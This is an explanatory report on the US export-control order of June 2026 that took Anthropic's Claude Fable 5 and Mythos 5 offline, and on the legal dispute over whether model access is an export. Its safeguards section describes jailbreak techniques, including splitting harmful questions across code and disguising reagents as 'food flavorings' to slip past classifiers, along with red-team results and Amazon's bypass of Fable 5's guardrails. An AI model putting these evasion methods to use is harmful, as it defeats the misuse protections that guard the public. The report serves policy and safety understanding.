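# Government restrictions on frontier AI models: how they are imposed, negotiated and lifted, and what they show about voluntary safety frameworks

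## Frontier models, their safeguards and the four ways a release can be limited

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build these models, and until recently they alone decided when to release one and to whom. Governments now take part in the decision. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone until 1 July. The British broadcaster LBC noted in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* that US export controls had for years concentrated on the chips and tools behind AI and had seldom applied to the use of the models themselves.

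### How a model reaches its users

Deployment means making a model available for use. Most people use a model through the developer's own app. Programmers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell that access to their own customers. A developer can also limit access to chosen partners, and its own staff usually work with a model before anyone outside does. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small approved group and widens access later. OpenAI used the term somewhat differently in 2019. As the British defence think tank RUSI recounts in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the company published GPT-2, an early language model, one version at a time, fearing that it could be used for disinformation.

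None of these channels gives users a copy of the model. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training, and a hosted model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or a cloud company. Users send text to those servers and get text back. Whoever runs the servers can cut off access in hours at most. LBC reported that late on the Friday of the June order, Amazon's cloud unit said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

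Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the model, run it on private machines and retrain it to remove its refusals, and no order can reach every copy. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model this way on 16 June 2026, four days after the US order. A US government testing centre later assessed it, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but could not have recalled it. RUSI argues that the debate about access focuses too much on hosted models, since some open models have come close to the frontier on tests of hacking ability, and the user's tools and skill matter a great deal. If so, switching off a hosted model mostly delays access to similar capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the open models are.

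### Safeguards, jailbreaks and safety frameworks

Safeguards are measures to prevent misuse of a deployed model. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They add safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. They also monitor use and reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted customers.

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past these measures. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, while a narrow one unlocks a single behaviour. Many jailbreaks disguise the question or the answer. One technique that Anthropic describes scatters fragments of a harmful question through computer code, then asks the model to reassemble and answer it. Another has the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the answer doesn't flag it. Such tricks can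 also make the model less accurate. Some of them cut its score on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions from 74% to as low as 32%.

Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts in its tests from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and slightly increased refusals of harmless questions, and outsiders whom the company paid to attack the system still found one universal jailbreak. In the second generation, a detector that needs little computing monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. This adds about 1% to the computing required. In some 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic still acknowledges that no AI system on the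 market has perfectly robust defences.

The company built those classifiers mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in mind, where few members of the public have a good reason to ask for the details. Software security is harder to police because an engineer looking for a flaw to fix asks the same question as an attacker looking for one to exploit. A classifier strict enough to stop the attacker will also get in the engineer's way, so developers pair classifiers with programmes that give vetted security professionals fuller access.

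A safety framework is a document in which a company states when it will require such measures of itself. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework. The company usually names dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, tests each new model for them, and commits to particular safeguards before deployment if the tests find them. The company writes the framework, can amend it, and runs most of the tests.

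### Four routes to a restriction

A government can limit a model's release by binding order, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. It can make an informal request, as the White House did that April when it told Anthropic that it opposed wider access to the model Claude Mythos Preview. It can also use a law written specifically for AI models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it. Finally, a company can choose to limit a release itself, as Anthropic had already done by keeping Mythos Preview from the public.

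The June order also relied on a statute, export-control law, which Congress wrote with goods and technology in mind. The AI Act states publicly what the Commission may ask for and on what grounds, while a company that receives an export-control letter or a phone call from the White House has much less guidance on either.

In practice the routes overlap. A request has force largely because of what might follow a refusal. After the June order, RUSI observed that what companies offer voluntarily "can also be commanded". If developers come to treat government approval as essential, the result is de facto licensing, in which nobody releases a model without approval even though no law requires it.

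### The government bodies and their powers

In the United States, the Commerce Department has the most forceful instrument, export controls, which it runs through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can notify a single company by an "is informed" letter that certain exports now need a licence. Jordan Schneider (2026) identifies the June restriction as such a letter in *Emergency Pod*, an episode of his ChinaTalk podcast. BIS's authority covers exports, including releases of technology to foreign nationals inside the country, but it has no general power to stop a company from serving Americans at home.

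The same department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, but cannot demand access to a model or block its release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the model's underlying capabilities.

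CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to its website. The new name fits a presidential directive of 29 September 2026 that has federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) and The News International's *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (2026). The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when it became CAISI. NIST still lists its functions as voluntary agreements, unclassified evaluations and help with voluntary standards. Nearly all the documents on the disputes of 2026 use the name CAISI.

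Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gives roles to two more bodies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", but it cannot compel a developer to submit one. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, advises on that decision and on the design of the review, but the order gives it no power to approve or refuse a release. Developers who take part let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out reading this arrangement as authority for mandatory licensing.

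The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation and publishes many of its results. It has no power to keep a model off the market.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the alarm of spring 2026

Most of these arrangements were new or untried when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of software flaws unknown to the software's developers in a few weeks, nearly all of them without human steering. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which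 runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws into an attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

The maintainers had patched these examples by the time of the announcement. Unreported flaws remain unpatched, though, and a model that can find them and write the attack code is as useful to a criminal as to a defender. Anthropic therefore withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to the partners of Project Glasswing, a programme for securing widely used software. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. It said that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone eventually, once its safeguards could block their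 most dangerous outputs, and that it would test new safeguards first on a less capable model.

Anthropic was describing a product it sells, and critics accused it of overhyping the danger, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access, tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran it against a simulated company network in which a complete takeover requires 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders,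 and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in. A newer version of Mythos has since completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

Financial officials acted first. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to an urgent meeting about the model, and the Bank of Canada met Canadian lenders the same week, as Bloomberg reported in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, then said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything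 out". Anthropic's announcement had mentioned discussions with US officials, but it presented the decision as the company's own and tied a wider release to better safeguards. In Hassett's account, the restriction was instead a concession to the government, which is a different route to limiting a release.

Other parts of the government wanted to use the model, even though the Pentagon and Anthropic were in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in February after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The NSA was nevertheless using Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Civilian departments also sought access so they could look for weak points in the power grid and the financial system. One official quoted in Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*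 (2026) accused the company of "fear tactics" and said they were working.

At the end of April Anthropic proposed to give about 70 more organisations access, which would have brought the total to around 120. The White House objected, and an administration official confirmed to Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore, that members of the administration had told the company so. One reason was security. The other, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, was that officials believed Anthropic was short of computing power and feared that more users would leave too little for the government's own use. This second concern is unrelated to whether the model would be safe with more users, and it shows that an informal request can rest on grounds other than safety when no statute limits those grounds.

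Five weeks later the expansion went ahead, and it was twice as large. On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was admitting about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after what it called close collaboration with the US government and others. The original partners had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But around the same time, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened Anthropic with export controls because a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had obtained Mythos. A source close to the company told Axios that the customer was a global telecom firm and that Anthropic had revoked its access without any such threat.

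In its June announcement, Anthropic also wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse of the model's hacking skills, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built them. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public. The guardrails barred its use in risky areas such as cybersecurity, and some users soon complained that they blocked too much.

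## How the United States took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers any flagged request instead, and the user is notified. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. Mythos 5 came without the hacking safeguards and was at first available only to customers who already had Mythos Preview, such as the Project Glasswing partners.

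The safeguards mattered a great deal because the public was now using a model with the abilities that Anthropic had withheld in April, and a thorough enough jailbreak would in principle have turned Fable 5 into Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It also paid outsiders to attack the classifiers, and they found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. But Anthropic disclosed in its launch announcement that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The company added that it probably could not rule such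 jailbreaks out, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch. To help catch them, it began keeping all customer traffic on the two models for 30 days.

The US government had also tested the safeguards, but accounts of what it concluded differ. According to Axios, Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company claimed only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and nobody had objected. Executive Order 14409 did not require approval, so even explicit approval would have had no clear legal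 effect. Anthropic had published a warning that a jailbreak could happen, and an administration official later complained, correctly, that it had distributed the model anyway.

### From Amazon's report to a 90-minute deadline

In the days after the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but officials disagreed. Their dispute is about what weaker models can do.

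Amazon told Anthropic what its researchers had found before it told the government. The government learned of the findings almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned them to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, not only Anthropic's. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports instead that Amazon was answering a request from the administration for feedback. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks. At least five other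 companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios, which did not name them.

*Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to examine the finding, and the agency answered that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released, at a time when Anthropic's expansion of access to Mythos had strained relations. The disputed telecommunications customer was South Korean, according to the Post. Part of the government therefore already wanted the export controls that followed Amazon's report.

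On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials told Politico they tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and heard that he was at a wellness retreat. A company spokesperson called this "absolutely false". A person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for Amodei around noon, the company offered other executives in the meantime, and he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes.

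Amodei then took part in three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official described the export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The person close to Anthropic replied that there had been no begging or asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline". David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to resolve the issue.

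Some reports say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the order. According to Axios' hour-by-hour account, which relies on a source at the company, the deadline was set earlier, in a phone call at 1 pm Eastern. The caller cited a "national security threat", gave no details and told Anthropic to take both models down. By this account, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before any written order arrived. The government first made an informal demand, then used its legal power when the company did not comply.

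### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it and addressed it to Amodei. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries an account by Bloomberg reporters who saw a copy. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a Commerce Department licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This included "deemed exports", the legal term for releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence and warned of criminal and civil penalties for violations.

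In the letter, Lutnick gave as his reason an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in China, Russia or another country on a US list of concern would use the models or get hold of them, according to Reuters' Karen Freifeld, who reported from a copy. The wording follows the regulation he invoked, which allows the department to send an "is informed" letter when it sees such a risk, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). By Bloomberg's and Anthropic's accounts, Lutnick did not give the facts behind his judgment. Anthropic concluded from its conversations with officials that the jailbreak was the cause.

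The concern was presumably that a foreign intelligence service that got past Fable 5's safeguards could use Mythos's hacking capabilities through an ordinary account. That would explain a rule aimed at China and Russia, but Lutnick's rule also covered Britain, Canada and every other ally. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, and lawyers dispute whether export law applies to remote use of a model.

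The government may have had a further reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor report, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group or how it had gained access, and Anthropic said officials had not raised the matter in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The claim comes from one anonymous source and lacks details, so it explains little about the order.

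Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had preceded the order and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Several agencies had clearly been consulting one another, but the Friday calls did not oblige them to put their evidence and any disagreements on record, as a formal review would have.

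The official documents give consistent dates, though some later accounts differ. When Lutnick ended the restriction, he withdrew "the controls in the June 12 letter", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Members of Congress gave the same date in their 18 June letter to him, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Anthropic dates the lifting of the controls to 30 June and the return of access to 1 July. *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, puts the shutdown a day after the order. Users lost access at about 10 pm Eastern on the same evening as the order, when it was already Saturday in London.

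### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic cut off Americans in the United States too, although Lutnick's letter did not forbid serving them. The company said it did so because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a German engineer working in Chicago. Many of Anthropic's customers are businesses, which employ foreigners or build the model into products for users Anthropic never deals with. Serving a foreigner by mistake could have brought criminal penalties.

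The cloud companies had to follow, so access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft ended too. Anthropic's other models stayed online everywhere.

The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Reuters reported in *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (The Express Tribune, 2026) that co-founder Chris Olah, the researcher Andrej Karpathy and the philosopher Amanda Askell were all born outside the United States, though it could not determine their citizenship. Dean Ball, a former White House official who worked on the administration's AI policy, predicted that Americans would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Identity checks might have let the company reopen the models to Americans, but they would have taken time to build, and foreign staff would still have needed a licence to work on the models.

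The government appears to have wanted the models taken offline, although Semafor reported that Anthropic "chose" to remove them completely. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. If the official is right, the licence requirement served as a recall. The Commerce Department could not simply forbid service to Americans, but it could impose a condition on foreign access that Anthropic could meet only by switching the models off.

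### What each side said in public

Anthropic said it was complying and apologised to its customers. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow potential jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It disagreed that this justified "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Two days before the order, Anthropic had itself called for US authorities to have the power to stop dangerous models. It wrote that such a power belongs in a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action met none of those criteria.

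In response, the senior White House official told Politico that colleagues had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not take a model down over a known vulnerability. Sacks wrote that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials complained to Axios that the company had failed to "honor" the recent executive order, although participation in the order's review is voluntary.

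Sacks also denied that the order was linked to the Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic. Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth connected the two, writing that "every passing day" proved his department right to have thrown the company out. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon and other agencies were still using Anthropic's most advanced models at the time. Hegseth's post shows that he welcomed the order, but there is no evidence that the earlier dispute caused it.

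### Customers and security teams

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it, but some had started to. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British member of parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 before the shutdown.

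The loss of Mythos 5 mattered more to security teams. Anthropic had expanded Project Glasswing ten days before the order, and companies with access to Mythos were using it to find flaws in their software and test new defenses. Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director under President Biden, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that defenders have limited time to repair their systems before attackers make full use of frontier models, and that the restriction shortened that time. She added that a ban limited to foreigners would also have been harmful, because security teams at American companies employ many people who are not US citizens. A company with such a team would have had to exclude those employees from the work or stop using Mythos.

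On Sunday 14 June, cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick and Cairncross in an open letter to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and Bloomberg Government more than a hundred, from companies including Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and Google. The signatories wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" and that no real risk justified it. Many of them work for firms that buy or sell such models, but Google competes directly with Anthropic, so its staff had no obvious commercial reason to help.

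The research firm Gartner noted that no government had previously blocked a model that customers were already using, and warned that it would probably happen again. Companies choosing an AI supplier now had to consider what the supplier's government might do, as well as whether the product worked.

### Allied governments

Throughout the spring, foreign governments had asked for access to Mythos so they could check their own systems. The European Commission had only recently received access to Anthropic's latest models when the United States issued the directive. The Commission said it was assessing what the directive meant for EU citizens. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that export control was "very poorly suited" to the government's purpose because it cut off allies just when they were supposed to be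 using the models for cyber defence.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded on 14 June while visiting Ireland on his way to the G7 summit in France. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said. Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes him as saying that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be if they failed to diversify. French politicians were blunter. Former prime minister Édouard Philippe called AI critical infrastructure, like electricity, and said that others can unplug whatever infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a 2027 presidential candidate, called the order a "wake-up call".

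Diversifying is difficult. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, especially models with published weights, which users can run with relatively little risk. But he thought no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make the administration reconsider. A White House spokesman said the administration was balancing innovation against security concerns that affected allies as well as the United States.

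Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington over the weekend. On Monday 15 June they met officials at the Commerce Department, and Cairncross joined them, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Both models were still offline for everyone.

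## Is giving someone access to a model an export?

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June depended on reading export law to mean that a company exports something when it lets a foreigner use its AI model. The department had never applied the law this way before. Congress and BIS wrote the relevant definitions to cover transfers of goods, blueprints and software. A user of Fable 5 receives only the model's answers, and lawyers disagree about whether the rules apply.

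### How export licensing works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the president broad power over exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export-control statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover physical goods, software and technology. The regulations use "technology" to mean information needed to develop, produce or use an item, such as the drawings for an engine part or an engineer's explanation of how to make it.

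Some items need a licence because of what they are. BIS lists them on the Commerce Control List and gives each entry a classification number. Other rules depend on who will use an item and for what, and they can apply to anything subject to the regulations, listed or not. BIS usually uses an "is informed" letter to extend such a rule privately to one company. Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters to American sellers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China, often before publishing a wider rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Using such a letter against every foreign national in the world departed from that practice.

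A licence requirement matters only if the company is exporting something. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export* (2016) defines an export to include sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". The definition also covers releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is deemed an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports* explains that US permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign for this purpose.

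Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person when that person inspects an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code, or when they exchange it in speech or writing. Giving someone a password can also require a licence, but only if the company knows that the password will lead to an unauthorised release.

### The two legal grounds in the letter

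Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which deals with emerging technology, and section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which deals with foreign military intelligence.

Under section 4817 of the U.S. Code, the president leads a process in which several departments identify emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The process must include a public comment period, and officials must consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would do much to stop its spread. The Commerce Department then controls the technologies identified through this process, and may use interim controls, including a notice to a single company.

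The word "interim" lets Commerce act before writing a full regulation, but the text doesn't appear to let it skip the identification. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the law required no interagency review, which is hard to reconcile with section 4817 unless officials had identified frontier models in an earlier process. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before, so there is little precedent.

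Kessler's statement fits section 744.22(b) much better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows BIS to act alone. BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations if it sees an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user from a listed country. The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus a group that includes Cuba, Iran and North Korea. The users are the intelligence arms of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Civilian intelligence services come under a different section.

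The regulation also covers military-intelligence "end uses", which it defines narrowly as work on weapons and other military items in support of a military-intelligence service. Hacking a power company does not clearly meet that definition. But BIS can instead rely on the risk of a forbidden user, which does not require it to show any link to weapons. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record offers some factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence could use the models, given their reported offensive abilities.

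The order is hard to describe as a control on "specific exports" because its requirement covers every foreigner on earth. The government's best answer is that the regulation covers listed users "wherever located", and a Chinese officer could open an account in Toronto under a false name. That would justify checking accounts in Toronto, but it is a weaker reason to close all of them. The chance to apply for a licence did not soften the order much, because BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

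### A prompt from a Canadian developer

Suppose a Canadian software developer who works for an American company asks Fable 5 to find a bug in some code. Her request goes to a server in the United States, where the model runs, and she gets back an explanation and corrected code.

It's unclear what item, if any, Anthropic has exported to her. The model's weights are the most natural candidate, but they stay on the server. Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown says Commerce had never before treated as controlled technology in their own right. The information in the model's answer does reach her, but it counts as "technology" only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item that the rules cover. Advice on an ordinary bug in her own company's program probably doesn't qualify.

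What the government has to show also depends on her location and immigration status. If she is in Toronto, it has to show that Anthropic sent an item out of the country, and Anthropic sent only the answer. If she is in Chicago on a work visa, nothing crossed a border, and the government has to show a release. She hasn't seen the model's weights or source code, so her exchange reveals very little about how Fable 5 works. If she is in Chicago with a green card, the deemed-export rule doesn't apply to her.

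Section 744.22 would not ordinarily require a licence in this case, because Canada is not on its list and a developer at an American company is not a military-intelligence user. After an "is informed" letter, however, BIS's own finding of a risk is enough to require one, and Anthropic can't avoid the requirement by showing that this particular user is harmless. If the letter is valid, whether Anthropic needs a licence to answer her depends on whether her exchange is an export.

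The rules fit foreign employees who work with model weights much better than they fit ordinary users. An Anthropic engineer from Canada who can open the weight files has access to the technology itself, and both critics and defenders of the order treat that as a likely release. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. But he also observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control limited to weights would not affect ordinary users and could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

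### The case against the order

BIS had told companies for years that remote use of software was generally not an export. In an advisory opinion on cloud computing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) wrote that renting out computing capacity is a service outside the regulations, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology. It added that the provider need not ask about customers' nationality. Seventeen years later, the department gave Anthropic an order that the company could apply to some users and not others only if it knew every user's nationality.

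The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs on rented machines, whereas Anthropic supplies the program that performs most of the customer's task. BIS warned that different facts could lead to a different result, and the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) stressed that the opinion covered only a limited scenario.

In January 2011, BIS issued an opinion that a foreign administrator does not receive a deemed export of customers' files merely by maintaining a cloud company's servers. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that other controlled technology the administrator can see remains subject to the rules. The opinion therefore offers little protection to Anthropic's own researchers, who work with the company's technology and not just with customers' stored files.

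*Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is the opinion closest to the case of Fable 5. A company had asked BIS about online stores where customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS answered that there was "no export of software", even though the customer could use every feature of the program. It therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence when certain foreign governments used restricted encryption software this way. On that reasoning, it is hard to see why a Canadian developer needs a licence to use an unlisted AI model.

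In the same paragraph, however, BIS wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not say when. A government lawyer would start with that sentence, because a language model returns information, and information can be technology. The Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* raised a more basic objection to the opinion, that a foreign customer uses the program in the cloud exactly as she would a downloaded copy. The danger may depend little on where the file is stored. Still, BIS based its distinction on that, left all three opinions on its website and let an industry rely on them.

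The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. The deemed-export rule covers source code "but not object code", although a skilled person can work backwards from object code to source code. The essay also cites a 2016 BIS rule, in which the bureau said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release. If giving a foreigner a program's entire object code isn't a deemed export, letting her send questions to a model seems even less like one.

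This works well for the developer in Chicago but less well for the one in Toronto, because the object-code exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States. Sending a controlled program abroad in object code is an ordinary export, so to protect the Toronto developer, Anthropic would have to rely on the fact that no program left the server.

The essay also describes section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts widely disseminated software, as a "plausible out". Fable 5 seems a poor fit for the exemption, since Anthropic opened the service to the public but never published the model. The exemption is more useful as a reply to the government. If letting someone use the model amounts to releasing it, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the world on 9 June, three days before the order. Otherwise, there was no deemed export for the government to control. Either reading creates a problem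 for the government over Fable 5, but not over Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use.

A related protection comes from the Berman Amendment, which bars the president from using emergency sanctions powers to control "informational materials" such as books and films. Section 4817 forbids Commerce to use its emerging-technology power over any technology that falls under the sanctions law's exceptions, which include the amendment. The Harvard essay describes the amendment as a limit that the export regulations lack, which is therefore not quite right for this order. No court has settled whether a model or its answers are informational materials. Even if they are, the protection applies to only one of Lutnick's two legal grounds.

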